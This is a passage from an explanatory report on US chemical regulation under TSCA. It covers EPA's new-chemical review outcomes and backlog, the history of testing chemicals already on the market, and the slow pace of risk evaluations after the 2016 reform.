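| Allowed without restrictions | 787 (34%) | 267 (66%) | 20 (14%) |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,036 (45%) | 79 (20%) | 86 (59%) |
| Prohibited, or prohibited until tested | 23 (1%) | 2 (under 1%) | 0 |
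| Withdrawn | 475 (20%) | 54 (13%) | 39 (27%) |
| Total completed | 2,321 | 402 | 145 |

EPA almost never bans a new chemical outright. The table lists 23 prohibitions, nine of which a federal appeals court overturned in March 2024. Withdrawals are about twenty times as common as prohibitions, and some are probably effectively refusals, since a company that expects EPA to ban its chemical or order an expensive test has little reason to wait for the order.

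EPA now routinely restricts new chemicals. It restricted 45% of notices after the reform, whereas it acted on fewer than 10% of new chemicals between 1979 and 2004. The two figures come from different counts, but new chemicals are unlikely to have become several times more dangerous. Either EPA used to let through many chemicals that needed restrictions, or it now restricts some that don't need them, or both.

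EPA cleared 66% of the notices it completed in 2019 and 14% in 2023 under the same statute, a difference that is harder to defend. The mix of chemicals may have varied, and some of those "allowed without restrictions" had a significant new use rule attached. Even so, the difference suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how the officials in charge interpret "not likely".

### The queue

The 90-day limit still applies, though EPA can extend it. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that on May 28, 2026, 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review had passed the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. Including exemption applications, EPA had 571 submissions pending on June 1, down from 584 in January, according to *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

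In the first ten months of fiscal year 2025, EPA received 138 notices and finished reviewing 126. At the start of August 2025, 427 notices were pending. At that rate of review, the agency would have needed almost three years to clear them, even if no more had arrived.

Bergeson & Campbell, another law firm, saw a promising sign in the 18 notices that EPA both received and decided in fiscal 2025, which took less than six months on average. This is weak evidence that reviews are getting faster, because any notice received and decided within the same fiscal year must have taken less than twelve months. The firm put the broader average at several years.

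EPA blames the reform for much of the delay, saying that the duty to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold. That probably overstates the extra work, because the chemicals that EPA used to drop would often have been the easiest to assess, and companies now file fewer premanufacture notices (167 in fiscal 2024, down from 416 in fiscal 2017).

The American Chemistry Council counts this drop in notices among the harms caused by slow reviews. It argues that delays also leave factories and capital idle and push companies to launch new chemicals abroad, including materials for semiconductors and batteries. Companies have reason to avoid a country where a review meant to take 90 days can take years. But the steepest drop in EPA's annual figures, from 371 notices to 178, came between fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2019. In 2019 EPA completed more reviews than in any later year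 and cleared most of the chemicals without restrictions, so slow and strict decisions can't be the whole explanation.

There is also a health argument for faster review, which the industry could make more of. Some new chemicals would replace older, more dangerous ones. While a safer degreasing solvent waits for approval, workers keep breathing the old one, which may never have been reviewed.

Companies cause some of the delay. Of the 427 notices pending in August 2025, 133 were waiting on the companies, which either owed EPA more information or had not signed a proposed order. Nearly a quarter of the risk assessments EPA finished in the previous ten months were rework, much of it to address new information or questions from the companies. Submitting test results at the start would probably prevent some of these delays.

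According to Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*, EPA's Inspector General recommended that the agency regularly review its guidance, record-keeping and staffing, and find out why its computer systems for confidential data kept failing. EPA agreed but had not finished the corrections by November 2025.

Funding for the new-chemicals programme is another difficulty. Industry fees cover about a quarter of it, and the authority to collect them was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). In February, a Senate committee released a draft bill that would extend the fees by twenty years and substantially change the review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program*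 (2026).

Health and labour groups reply that faster approval is the wrong goal if EPA still lets dangerous chemicals through. In October 2025, the United Auto Workers, Alaska Community Action on Toxics and the Environmental Defense Fund asked a federal court to make EPA tighten its 2024 rule on new-chemical reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Critics Say EPA Chemicals Rule Fails to Protect Workers, Public* (2025) reports that the groups want better protection for workers and the exclusion of certain hazardous chemicals from quick approvals.

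### Data centres, chips and the August 2026 suit

EPA generally tries to review submissions in the order they arrive. In September 2025, however, it announced that it would give priority to submissions received on or after September 29 for chemicals used in data centres or in the components that qualifying data-centre projects need (EPA, 2025). Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the aim was to make America "the artificial intelligence capital of the world".

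To qualify for EPA's priority review of new chemicals used in data centres, a data-centre project must have taken "concrete steps" in planning, and the chemical company must have a "tangible relationship" with somebody involved, according to EPA criteria quoted in Jones Day's *EPA Prioritizes TSCA Review of New Chemicals Used in Data Centers*. The previous administration also sped up reviews of some chemicals, including battery components and alternatives to fossil fuels, according to Inside EPA's *EPA Prioritizes Data Center-Related New Chemicals For TSCA Review* (2025).

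Both administrations ranked chemicals by their usefulness to an industry they wanted to help, rather than by risk. Moving a chemical to the front of the queue doesn't necessarily make its review less careful, but unless EPA hires more reviewers, other chemicals will wait longer, including any that would replace more harmful ones.

EPA justified quick reviews of PFAS for chip making by describing a "closed-loop" system that limits exposure, according to *EPA accelerates semiconductor PFAS approvals amid pollution concerns*, an Environmental Health News summary of a *Guardian* report. Critics answered that chip factories discharge significant amounts of PFAS waste into air and water. If they are right, EPA's exposure estimates for these chemicals are too low, even if its toxicity predictions are accurate.

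On August 14, 2026, the Sierra Club and CHIPS Communities United, a coalition of unions, environmental advocates and community groups, announced a suit against EPA in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit over the agency's approval of two new semiconductor chemicals. Earthjustice's *Groups Sue EPA Over Approval of Toxic Semiconductor Chemicals*, a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that EPA approved the chemicals for immediate use although it had identified possible risks of cancer, neurological harm and sudden death, and admitted it lacked the information to calculate the full extent of those risks.

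EPA approved the two chemicals with conditions. According to Bergeson (2026), in *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, each company signed a consent order requiring it to stop production after a set time unless it or an industry consortium has submitted certain test results. The consortium deals with photoacid generators, compounds that release acid when exposed to light, which helps print circuit patterns on chips. The chemicals' case numbers, P-26-0045 and P-26-0029, indicate that EPA received both notices in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. It therefore approved the chemicals within eleven months, while hundreds of others had been waiting for more than a year.

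When EPA has too little information to judge a chemical, it can make the company finish the tests before selling it, or it can allow sales under restrictions while testing continues. It chose restrictions for these two chemicals. Morone and Woodhouse recommended a similar sequence, with precautions first and tests while the precautions are in force. This approach protects people only if the precautions are strict enough, which EPA will have trouble showing if, as Earthjustice says, it could not calculate the risks.

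## Why most chemicals already on the market went untested after 1976

EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical after receiving notice of it. It had no deadline for reviewing most of the 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, so it could leave them unexamined for decades. The main exceptions were the chemicals on the Interagency Testing Committee's priority list. Within a year of the committee listing a chemical, EPA had to either start writing a rule requiring companies to test it or publish its reasons for not doing so.

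The list could hold only fifty chemicals at a time. Even if EPA had dealt with all fifty every year, it would have needed more than 1,200 years to get through 62,000. Congress was betting that a small share of the chemicals posed most of the risk, that the committee could identify that share, and that EPA would act on the list.

### The one-year deadline

The committee first met in February 1977, two months early, and in October it named ten chemicals or groups of chemicals. By April 1980 it had added 28 more. According to GAO's *EPA Is Slow To Carry Out its Responsibility To Control Harmful Chemicals* (1980), EPA had not required testing for any of the 38, and for all but five it had let the one-year deadline pass without starting a rulemaking.

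EPA said it could not propose test rules for the first ten until it had proposed standards for how laboratories should run the tests. It planned as many as 62 standards for environmental effects alone. It also had its staff review about 95% of what had been published on a chemical over the previous 30 to 50 years. For benzidine dyes, that meant about 400 literature searches and 35,000 references. The director of the division responsible thought that reviewing only the last 10 to 15 years of research would capture most of what mattered at roughly half the cost. Other officials worried that a company would attack the rule with an old study that EPA had missed.

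Staff also examined every possible effect of a chemical, not just the ones the committee had asked about. There was a reason for each of these choices, but together they made the process very slow. EPA estimated that it would need at least 18 months to publish an advance notice (a preliminary announcement that it was considering a rule) and more than five years to finish a typical rule. GAO calculated that, with time for the tests themselves, nine or more years could pass before EPA restricted a harmful chemical.

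The agency was short of scientists too. In 1979 it moved staff from assessing existing chemicals to drafting test rules, and the assessments almost stopped. In 1977 EPA's administrator had promised to look seriously at 15 chemicals for which there was already significant evidence of injury. Thirteen of them entered the assessment process, but by mid-1980 EPA had reached decisions on three, all of which it dropped.

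Testing lagged partly because new programmes are difficult to start, and partly because EPA put more effort into new chemicals. One reason for this focus was that other federal laws already gave the government some control over existing chemicals. GAO's *EPA's Efforts To Identify and Control Harmful Chemicals in Use* (1984) acknowledges some progress after 1982, but describes the existing-chemicals programme as a low priority whose funding had been falling since fiscal year 1981.

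### Two lawsuits over delay

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued EPA in May 1979. By then the committee had recommended 18 substances for testing, and EPA had not begun a rule for any of them. EPA argued that the Act required it only to report on its progress. The court rejected that reading in 1980 (*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Costle*, Environmental Law Reporter). A later order (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981) held the agency to a schedule for clearing the backlog from the committee's first five reports. In July 1980 EPA proposed its first test rules, for chloromethane and the chlorinated benzenes.

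In late 1981 EPA began accepting voluntary testing programmes that it had negotiated with manufacturers, instead of issuing rules. Officials told GAO in 1982 that an agreement could get tests started within 18 months of the committee's recommendation, while a final rule took at least two and a half to three years. NRDC sued again, together with the industrial unions of the AFL-CIO, the main American labour federation.

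Judge Kevin Duffy decided the second case, *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in 1984. He noted that in more than seven years the committee had designated 73 chemicals and EPA had not completed a single test rule. EPA defended the agreements by arguing that the Act called for a rule only where testing was "necessary" to produce missing data, and that no rule was necessary because the companies had already agreed to test. Duffy replied that EPA would hardly have negotiated the tests unless it thought the data were missing.

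Duffy also explained why an agreement was a poor substitute for a rule. A rule exposed a company to penalties if it failed to test, required prompt public notice of the results, and let citizens sue to enforce it. EPA could still negotiate a testing plan and then write it into a rule. Duffy ruled the agreements unlawful and found that EPA had unreasonably delayed final rules on three chemicals or chemical groups that the committee had recommended in 1977 and 1978. He disagreed with NRDC on other points, finding that EPA could meet the deadline by publishing an advance notice within the year and could write its rules in two stages.

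The earliest final rule listed in *Testing Rules Under TSCA 1984-2016* (2016) is for the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane. It is dated October 10, 1984, almost eight years after Ford signed the Act.

Duffy probably read the statute correctly, but EPA's concern about speed was reasonable. The eventual compromise was the enforceable consent agreement, a negotiated testing plan with procedural safeguards equivalent to those of a rule. By 2004, about 60 chemicals were under some form of negotiated agreement, according to *TSCA—Chemical Testing Issues* (Bergeson, Campbell and Hutton, 2005).

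### Evidence before evidence

More staff would not have removed the "logical paralysis" that Wilson and Schwarzman describe. Its severity depended on how much evidence EPA needed before it could order a test, and in two 1988 cases the courts required fairly little.

In the first case, manufacturers of fluoroalkenes argued that EPA had to show that people were exposed to enough of the chemicals to suffer serious harm if they proved toxic. A federal appeals court disagreed, ruling that EPA needed only a reasonable and legitimate cause for concern, though it could not order tests out of mere "scientific curiosity". In the second, another appeals court held that EPA did not have to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. It needed a "more-than-theoretical basis" for thinking that exposure occurred and that the substance was toxic enough at that level to be a concern. EPA could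 infer exposure from how people made and used the chemical, and even a rare or single dose could count. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* notes the court's reasoning that EPA can require testing at a lower probability of harm than it needs to restrict a chemical.

So "paralysis" is too strong a word when a chemical resembles a known poison. It fits much better when a chemical has no toxicity data and no closely related chemical has been tested, because EPA can then offer only theory.

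The Act's other route, through large volumes and wide exposure, was meant for such cases. EPA relied on it entirely in its rule for cumene, an industrial solvent and raw material, as Judge Garwood observed in the manufacturers' 1990 challenge. The manufacturers complained that EPA had never explained what it meant by "substantial" quantities and "substantial" exposure. The court agreed and sent the rule back for an explanation, which EPA published in May 1993. Bergeson and colleagues set out the thresholds:

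- Companies make or import at least 1 million pounds of the chemical a year.
- In addition, at least 1 million pounds or 10% of production, whichever is lower, enters the environment each year, or the chemical reaches at least 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. EPA could also accept smaller numbers of people, case by case, where their exposure was unusually direct.

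Suppose companies make 3 million pounds of a degreasing solvent a year and 1,500 workers use it. EPA can order tests without evidence that the solvent is harmful if it can document that those workers use it, though companies often attacked its exposure figures as outdated. If companies make only 900,000 pounds, production falls below the million-pound threshold, and EPA needs some evidence of toxicity no matter how many people breathe the solvent. Only about 3,000 chemicals exceeded a million pounds a year. EPA thought about 16,000 were of possible concern because of their volume and structure, so it could not order tests on at least 13,000 of those without some evidence of toxicity.

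Meeting the legal standard was also expensive. EPA officials told GAO in 1994 that a rule for one chemical could take 24 to 30 months and cost the agency $68,500 to $234,000. A basic set of screening tests cost about $200,000 a few years later, so the government could spend as much ordering the tests as the company spent running them. At the low figure, writing rules one at a time for all 16,000 chemicals would have cost about $1.1 billion. EPA's budget for reviewing existing chemicals and managing their risks that year was $11.2 million.

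EPA tried the obvious remedy of covering many chemicals in one rule. Between 1991 and 2000 it proposed four large rules. One would have required reproductive and developmental tests of ten chemicals, another would have covered 21 air pollutants, and a third would have covered 37 chemicals made in high volumes. None of these three was final by early 2005, almost fourteen years after EPA proposed the first. EPA did finish the fourth, on how readily chemicals pass through skin, after cutting the list from 47 chemicals to 34. The courts don't deserve much of the blame for this record, because the cumene ruling required only that EPA supply criteria, which it had done by 1993.

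### What EPA reviewed and what companies tested

GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reports that EPA and the committee had identified less than 1% of the Inventory for testing. EPA had complete test data on six chemicals and had not finished assessing them. It still took more than two years on average to finalize a proposed rule. Committee members often missed meetings, which GAO thought might help explain why the committee lacked data it needed. GAO asked EPA to assign enough staff to finish test rules in a reasonable time, and later recorded that the agency was working on the backlog but lacked the resources it needed.

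A year later, GAO counted 22 chemicals with test results since 1976, of which EPA had assessed 13. According to a follow-up, EPA had reviewed 16 chemicals. It took no further action on eight, referred four to other agencies or offices for possible regulation, considered more tests for two, and was waiting for further results on the last two. Sixteen is very few chemicals to review in fifteen years, but taking no action on half of them isn't a failure in itself, because a test that clears a chemical is still useful.

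The pace of testing did not pick up much. By May 1994 EPA had issued 30 test rules covering 121 chemicals. In March 2004 an EPA official still put the number at about 120 and said the agency had formally decided not to test another 250. GAO told the Senate in 2006 that EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Later rules added a few dozen, bringing the total to roughly 200 to 250 by 2015. The next year, Congress gave EPA the power to demand tests by direct order.

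Companies tested some chemicals without a rule requiring it. By 1994 they had voluntarily agreed to test 230, nearly twice as many as the rules covered. Universities and the federal National Toxicology Program tested others. The number of chemicals under test rules therefore measures what EPA achieved with its legal powers, not everything that was known about chemicals.

EPA reviewed more chemicals than it tested. By 1994 it had reviewed the risks of about 1,200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals, or 2%. At its rate of about 100 a year, reviewing the 16,000 of possible concern would have taken 160 years. But in a review, EPA only collected whatever data existed, usually within 12 to 16 weeks, and filled the gaps with computer models. Reviews often left out some of a chemical's uses, which could number a hundred or more. GAO added that many finished reviews might be out of date because production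 had grown or new uses had appeared.

EPA estimated that reviewing each chemical would take about 100 staff hours. If that is right, 80 people could have reviewed all 16,000 chemicals in ten years. Congress could have afforded this, and the reviews would have helped rank chemicals for testing, but they would not have produced the missing toxicity data.

### What "untested" means

The claim that most chemicals are untested usually comes from the National Research Council's 1984 study. The National Toxicology Program commissioned it in 1980 to learn how much testing remained to be done. The researchers combined lists of pesticides, cosmetic ingredients, drugs, food additives and industrial chemicals into one list of 65,725 entries, or about 53,500 different substances after allowing for duplicates. They could not look up all of these, so they randomly sampled 675 from the various categories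 and searched for toxicity data on each.

The researchers then randomly chose 100 of the sampled substances that had at least a set minimum of data, and judged whether the tests were good enough to assess the danger to human health. Reviewing even these 100 took thousands of hours over three years, and the files filled about two cubic metres.

The finding that 78% of high-volume industrial chemicals (over 1 million pounds a year) lacked minimal toxicity data comes from the sample of 675. The closer examination showed how little data the other 22% had. The National Research Council estimated that data were complete enough for a full health assessment of 18% of drugs, 10% of pesticides, 5% of food additives and 2% of cosmetic ingredients. None of the 40 industrial chemicals examined had complete data. This order is roughly what one would expect if companies test what the law requires them to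 test.

The broad conclusion holds despite the small sample of forty chemicals, only ten of which were in the high-volume group. None of those ten had a complete file, which is statistically compatible with complete files for as many as a quarter of similar chemicals. But the ten came from the 22% of high-volume chemicals with at least minimal data, and a quarter of that 22% is less than 6% of the whole group.

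The study also did not assess how toxic the substances were, so nobody can use the 78% to estimate how many chemicals are dangerous. The researchers worked without companies' unpublished results, so a manufacturer may have known more than the public did.

In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund repeated the exercise for high-volume chemicals with a different standard, the minimum screening set that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed on. The health part of the set covered the effects of single and repeated doses, genetic damage in cell cultures and live animals, reproduction, and development before birth. The Fund drew 100 chemicals at random from those already receiving attention under major environmental laws. For 71 of them, the public record did not contain the full set of health data.

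Most of those 71 had been tested in some way. More than 90% of the sample had some test of acute toxicity, which usually means finding the dose that kills. The gaps were in testing for slower and subtler harm. Nobody had published a test for cancer for 63% of the sample, for nerve damage for 67%, or for effects on the immune system for 86%.

EPA published its own count in 1998, covering about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. It found the full set of screening data for 7% of the chemicals, part of the set for 50% and none of it for 43%.

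| Count | Chemicals covered | What counted as a gap | Share with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1984 | Random sample of high-volume industrial chemicals | Less than minimal toxicity data | 78% |
| Environmental Defense Fund, 1997 | 100 high-volume chemicals already under regulatory attention | Incomplete health screening set | 71% |
| EPA, 1998 | About 2,800 high-volume chemicals | Incomplete screening set | 93% |
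| EPA, 1998 | The same chemicals | No screening data at all | 43% |

The change from 78% to 71% and then to 93% doesn't show a trend, because the studies used different standards and looked at different chemicals. EPA found complete data for 55% of the chemicals whose releases factories had to report to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and for 7% of the others. The Environmental Defense Fund had sampled chemicals that regulators were already watching, which probably explains much of why its result looked better than EPA's.

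Chemicals stay on the Inventory after production ends, so not all of the roughly 83,000 entries it had by 2009 were in use, though campaigners have often treated them as if they were. Wilson and Schwarzman report that for 2005 companies declared only 6,200 chemicals made or imported in amounts above 25,000 pounds per site, and that the 3,000 or so high-volume chemicals accounted for more than 99% of the volume in 2002. In 2019, GAO counted more than 40,000 active substances, about half the Inventory.

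This makes the record look somewhat better, since a chemical that nobody makes hardly needs a test. But even if all of the fewer than 200 chemicals tested under EPA's orders had been high-volume chemicals, they would make up less than 7% of that group. Abandoned entries also can't explain the finding that 78% lacked minimal data, because that finding was about chemicals made by the million pounds.

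### The High Production Volume Challenge

The Environmental Defense Fund concluded from its 1997 study that, because government had failed for so long, manufacturers should take direct responsibility for the missing data. EPA took up the idea, and in October 1998 its administrator, Carol Browner, wrote to the heads of more than 900 chemical companies asking them to supply screening data on their high-volume chemicals voluntarily. The Environmental Defense Fund and the industry's main trade associations joined the programme, which EPA called the High Production Volume Challenge.

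The programme sought data on about 2,800 chemicals, and cost was never a good reason for leaving them untested. At $200,000 per chemical, a full set of tests would have cost $560 million in total, and the actual cost would have been lower because some of the data already existed for half of them. American sales of synthetic organic chemicals were $85 billion in 1991 alone.

Companies eventually agreed to cover about 2,200 of the chemicals, more than ten times the number EPA had made companies test in the previous thirty years. This is the best argument for a voluntary approach, in which EPA did not have to prove anything about a chemical before asking companies to cover it.

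EPA also had little recourse when a company declined or did the work badly. GAO noted in 2006 that the industry had still not agreed to provide data on more than 200 high-volume chemicals, which became known as orphans. Companies were not always evading the request. When the Environmental Defense Fund looked at 532 chemicals without a sponsor in 2004, it judged that half were probably no longer made in high volumes and that 156 were likely to be true orphans. EPA had proposed its rule for 37 high-volume chemicals in 2000, but the rule was still unfinished more than four years later, so it put little pressure on companies.

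There was also a dispute over the quality of the data. Wilson and Schwarzman say that late, incomplete and poor submissions substantially limited the programme. When EPA announced in 2008 that it would rank about 6,750 chemicals by risk, they objected that it would be relying on incomplete data, much of it hidden by trade-secret claims. Even with good data, EPA could restrict a chemical only if it proved an unreasonable risk, which was much harder than justifying a test.

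On balance, the Challenge did more to fill the gap than the test rules had. It worked best for companies that were willing to cooperate, and EPA still had to use the slow rules for everyone else. Some of the orphan chemicals went back to the Interagency Testing Committee, whose priority list still included 45 of them in 2021, according to EPA's *Seventy-Fourth Report of the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee* (2021).

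The committee's current status is unclear. In *EPA Abandons Setting Chemical Testing Priorities* (2025), PEER, a group that represents public employees on environmental issues, accuses EPA of dropping the updates that the law requires every six months. EPA's page *Interagency Testing Committee*, updated in March 2026, still describes the committee as meeting every six months and sending its recommendations to the administrator.

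### Why academic research did not fill the gap

Scientists outside government and industry publish thousands of papers on toxic substances every year, and could gradually work through the neglected ones. In *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011) counted how often each chemical came up in 119,636 articles that 78 environmental and toxicology journals published between 2000 and 2009. They identified the chemicals by the registry numbers attached to each article.

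The ten most studied chemicals were all metals or similar elements, led by copper with 9,573 articles and lead with 8,926. The top twenty changed little over the decade, and scientists had already studied them heavily in the twentieth century.

For comparison, the researchers looked up thirteen chemicals that EPA had listed in 2006 as high priorities because data were lacking on both their hazards and people's exposure to them. Together they came up 352 times in the decade, and 1,3-dichlorobenzene accounted for 242 of those. At least four did not come up at all. Copper alone had about 27 times as many articles as the whole group.

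The paper's title refers to the line in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have. Grandjean and colleagues suggest some ordinary causes. Laboratories already have instruments that measure metals inexpensively and can produce hundreds of results a week. A supervisor who built a career on lead will tend to steer students towards it, because a publishable result is likely, and away from an obscure compound that may need a new method and turn out to be harmless.

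Counting articles is a crude measure, because an article that reports a single measurement of copper in river mud counts the same as a major review. Some of the attention is also deserved, since lead still poisons people and researchers keep finding effects at lower doses. But one more paper on lead is less likely to change a regulator's decision than the first decent study of a high-volume chemical about which almost nothing is known.

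EPA's priority list hardly changed what researchers chose to study. Articles on the thirteen chemicals rose from 36 a year before the agency published the list to 39 a year afterwards. The clearest exception was triclocarban, an antibacterial ingredient in soap, which came up eight times in 2000–2006 and 35 times in 2007–2010. Naming a chemical as a priority may be enough to prompt research when it is in a common household product, but for a little-known industrial intermediate, someone probably has to order the test or pay for it.

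## How the 2016 reform ranks and evaluates existing chemicals

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act amended TSCA to require EPA to work through the chemicals already on the market, with a deadline for each step. For the previous forty years, no law had required this. The House passed the bill 403 to 12, the Senate passed it by voice vote, and President Barack Obama signed it on June 22, 2016.

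### Why industry and health groups accepted it

Chemical companies wanted a stronger federal law because states were writing their own rules while EPA did little about existing chemicals. Washington State, for example, banned flame retardants that disrupt thyroid hormones. In *TSCA 2.0*, Schmidt (2016) quotes an industry lawyer, Martha Marrapese, on how hard it was to comply with ten different state laws to sell one product in fifty states. Mike Walls of the American Chemistry Council said this frustration eventually led its member companies to accept that reform was urgent. According to Denison, the companies also needed to restore confidence in their products.

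Health groups wanted EPA to restrict more dangerous chemicals, since by one count it had issued rules to control just nine by 2011. Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, and David Vitter, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced a compromise bill in May 2013, two weeks before Lautenberg died. Many people thought the bill was flawed, but it gave the two sides something to negotiate over.

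Lawmakers argued for three years about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The final law preserved state restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016, and California's Proposition 65, which requires the state to list chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. New state restrictions on a high-priority chemical have to wait while EPA evaluates it. If EPA then finds that a use poses no unreasonable risk, states generally cannot ban that use without a waiver.

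The compromise therefore gave industry a single national decision on each chemical and gave health groups an agency that was required to make it. It also made EPA's mistakes more serious, because states can no longer easily act when EPA wrongly clears a chemical. Daniel Rosenberg of NRDC called the new TSCA "a much better law", but thought its value to public health would depend on the quality of EPA's evaluations.

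### From the Inventory to a finding

EPA first had to find out which chemicals companies still used. Walls, giving the industry's estimate, expected 12,000 to 15,000 chemicals to be in use, while Denison expected 30,000 to 50,000. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) puts the number at 42,039 in February 2022, about three times the industry's estimate.

EPA picks candidates from these and screens them for hazard and exposure, which took a year for the most recent group. It then designates each one as high priority if it may present an unreasonable risk, or low priority if it does not need an evaluation for now. In February 2020 EPA designated 20 chemicals as low priority. Whenever EPA finishes evaluating a high-priority chemical, it must designate at least one more to take its place.

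After EPA designates a chemical, it has six months to publish the scope of the evaluation, which lists the hazards, exposures, groups of people and conditions of use EPA expects to consider. A condition of use is a way people make, use or discard the chemical, such as degreasing metal parts or stripping paint. EPA must publish a draft, take comments and issue a final evaluation within three years of designation, or three and a half with an extension.

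At the end of the evaluation, EPA decides whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. EPA used to weigh a chemical's benefits in this decision, but the 2016 law forbids it to consider costs at this stage. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose restrictions within a year.

The law also requires EPA to consider people who are more exposed or more easily harmed than most, such as infants, children, pregnant women, workers and the elderly. A solvent that is safe for the average adult can still present an unreasonable risk if it harms the fetus of a pregnant worker.

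When data are missing, EPA can now send a company a test order, which directs it to run a study, instead of writing a test rule. Charles Auer, by then a consultant, expected EPA to order inexpensive screening tests first and more demanding ones if the results looked bad. He was optimistic that this would "crack the test data problem". But Congress still did not require a minimum set of data on every chemical, so a company can wait until EPA asks.

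### Twenty at a time

The law required EPA to start ten evaluations within six months of its passage. Since the end of 2019, EPA has also been required to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at any time. If EPA finishes 20 every three years, it would take 150 years to evaluate a thousand chemicals and 6,000 years to evaluate the roughly 40,000 in active use.

EPA is not expected to evaluate all 40,000 active chemicals, since it can set harmless ones aside as low priority. But even if only one in forty needs a full evaluation, evaluating those 1,000 chemicals would take 150 years at the required minimum of twenty at a time, though EPA may evaluate more.

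The ranking matters a great deal because EPA completes fewer than seven evaluations a year. At that rate, the chemical ranked 300th waits 45 years, and many of the people who worked with it will be dead by then. If EPA could evaluate every chemical within five years, ranking a dangerous one near the bottom would add only a few years of exposure.

EPA has been much slower than that. The table shows where the evaluations stood on October 22, 2026, according to EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*.

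| Group | Evaluation began | Chemicals | Finished | Draft published | Earlier stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | December 2016 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First high-priority group | December 2019 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Requested by manufacturers | 2019–2020 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second high-priority group | December 2024 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 38 | 22 | 10 | 6 |

EPA has finished 22 evaluations in a little over ten years, or about two a year. At that rate, 1,000 chemicals would take around 470 years. EPA spent part of the early years writing procedures and hiring staff, so the average may understate how fast it can work now. It finished six in December 2025 alone.

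EPA met its deadline for only one of the 30 chemicals in the first two groups, the solvent methylene chloride. It finished the other nine evaluations in the first group between two and seven months late. Delays were longer in the 2019 group, whose ten finished evaluations took nearly six years on average. EPA completed the earliest in September 2024, more than a year after the extended deadline.

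Environmental and industry groups both sued over the delays. In April 2024, EPA tentatively agreed to finish 22 overdue evaluations by the end of 2026 (Borst 2024, *EPA agrees to new deadlines for overdue chemical reviews*). Under the schedule Bergeson & Campbell describe, the deadline for the last ten high-priority chemicals is December 31, 2026.

A judge had already moved EPA's deadline for evaluating 1,2-dichloroethane, a raw material for vinyl chloride, from December 2025 to April 2026, according to E&E News' *EPA rushes to finish 6 chemical reviews by year’s end*. In October EPA had still not published a draft evaluation of the flame retardant triphenyl phosphate, although the scope of that evaluation dates from August 2020. Since the public normally gets about two months to comment on a draft, EPA can hardly finish the evaluation in time.

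EPA has also fallen below the minimum of 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation. It has finished evaluating ten of the twenty chemicals designated in 2019 and has designated five replacements, which leaves 15 under evaluation by its own table. As of October 2026, four of the five replacements did not yet have a draft scope, although the law allows three months for one.

### Staff, fees and test orders

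EPA mainly blames a lack of money and staff for the delays. Its funding for the programme stayed roughly level for the first six years after the reform, while its duties grew. Auditors agreed that resources were short but also criticized the agency's planning. The EPA Office of Inspector General did so in *Lack of Planning Risks EPA's Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020), and in 2023 GAO found that EPA still had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the scientists it needed. Better planning might have shortened the delays, but it could not have raised the number of evaluations from two a year to several hundred.

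The law lets EPA recover up to a quarter of the programme's costs through fees on companies, but EPA told GAO that its first fee schedule brought in about 13% of estimated costs, and that the estimate was "artificially low". By mid-2026 the makers of a high-priority chemical together owed $4,287,000 for its evaluation, with half due within 180 days of the final scope. Because the final scopes for the five newest chemicals were overdue, EPA could not yet collect about $10.7 million in first instalments, which would help pay for more staff.

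Staffing may fall further. Beveridge & Diamond report that EPA's budget plan for fiscal year 2027 would cut the equivalent of 61.2 full-time employees from work on TSCA.

EPA has made little recent use of test orders, which were meant to replace its slow test rules. It issued none between October 2024 and late June 2026, and the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expected none until companies had submitted the unpublished health and safety studies they already held on 16 chemicals. Reading those studies first is sensible because it avoids paying twice for the same information and spares laboratory animals, but EPA has postponed the deadline for submitting them to May 2027.

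That is too late for the five chemicals designated in December 2024, whose evaluations are due by December 2027, or June 2028 with an extension. Even if EPA read the studies the day they arrived and immediately ordered a two-year cancer test, the results would come in May 2029 at the earliest. EPA would have to finish the evaluation without those results or miss another deadline.

### The worst chemicals or the best-studied ones

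EPA drew the first ten chemicals from its Work Plan, a list of 90 that it had compiled before the reform, and at least half of the next twenty had to come from the same list. A chemical could qualify for the Work Plan if it was a known or probable carcinogen, might harm children or the nervous system, persisted in the environment, was used in children's products, or had been detected in people's bodies. Several of these criteria favour chemicals that somebody has already studied, because a chemical that nobody has tested for cancer can't be listed as a known carcinogen, and surveys of blood and urine detect only the chemicals that laboratories test for.

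The first ten chemicals fit this pattern. *Population susceptibility* (Koman, Singla and colleagues, 2019) lists their known hazards in a table. Federal agencies had already classified seven as known or likely human carcinogens, among them asbestos and trichloroethylene. Two others, a flame retardant and a solvent, were known to harm reproduction or development. Only Pigment Violet 29, a colouring for plastics and paints, had little data on its hazards. The data came from a few industry-sponsored studies, whose sponsors concluded that the pigment was not toxic.

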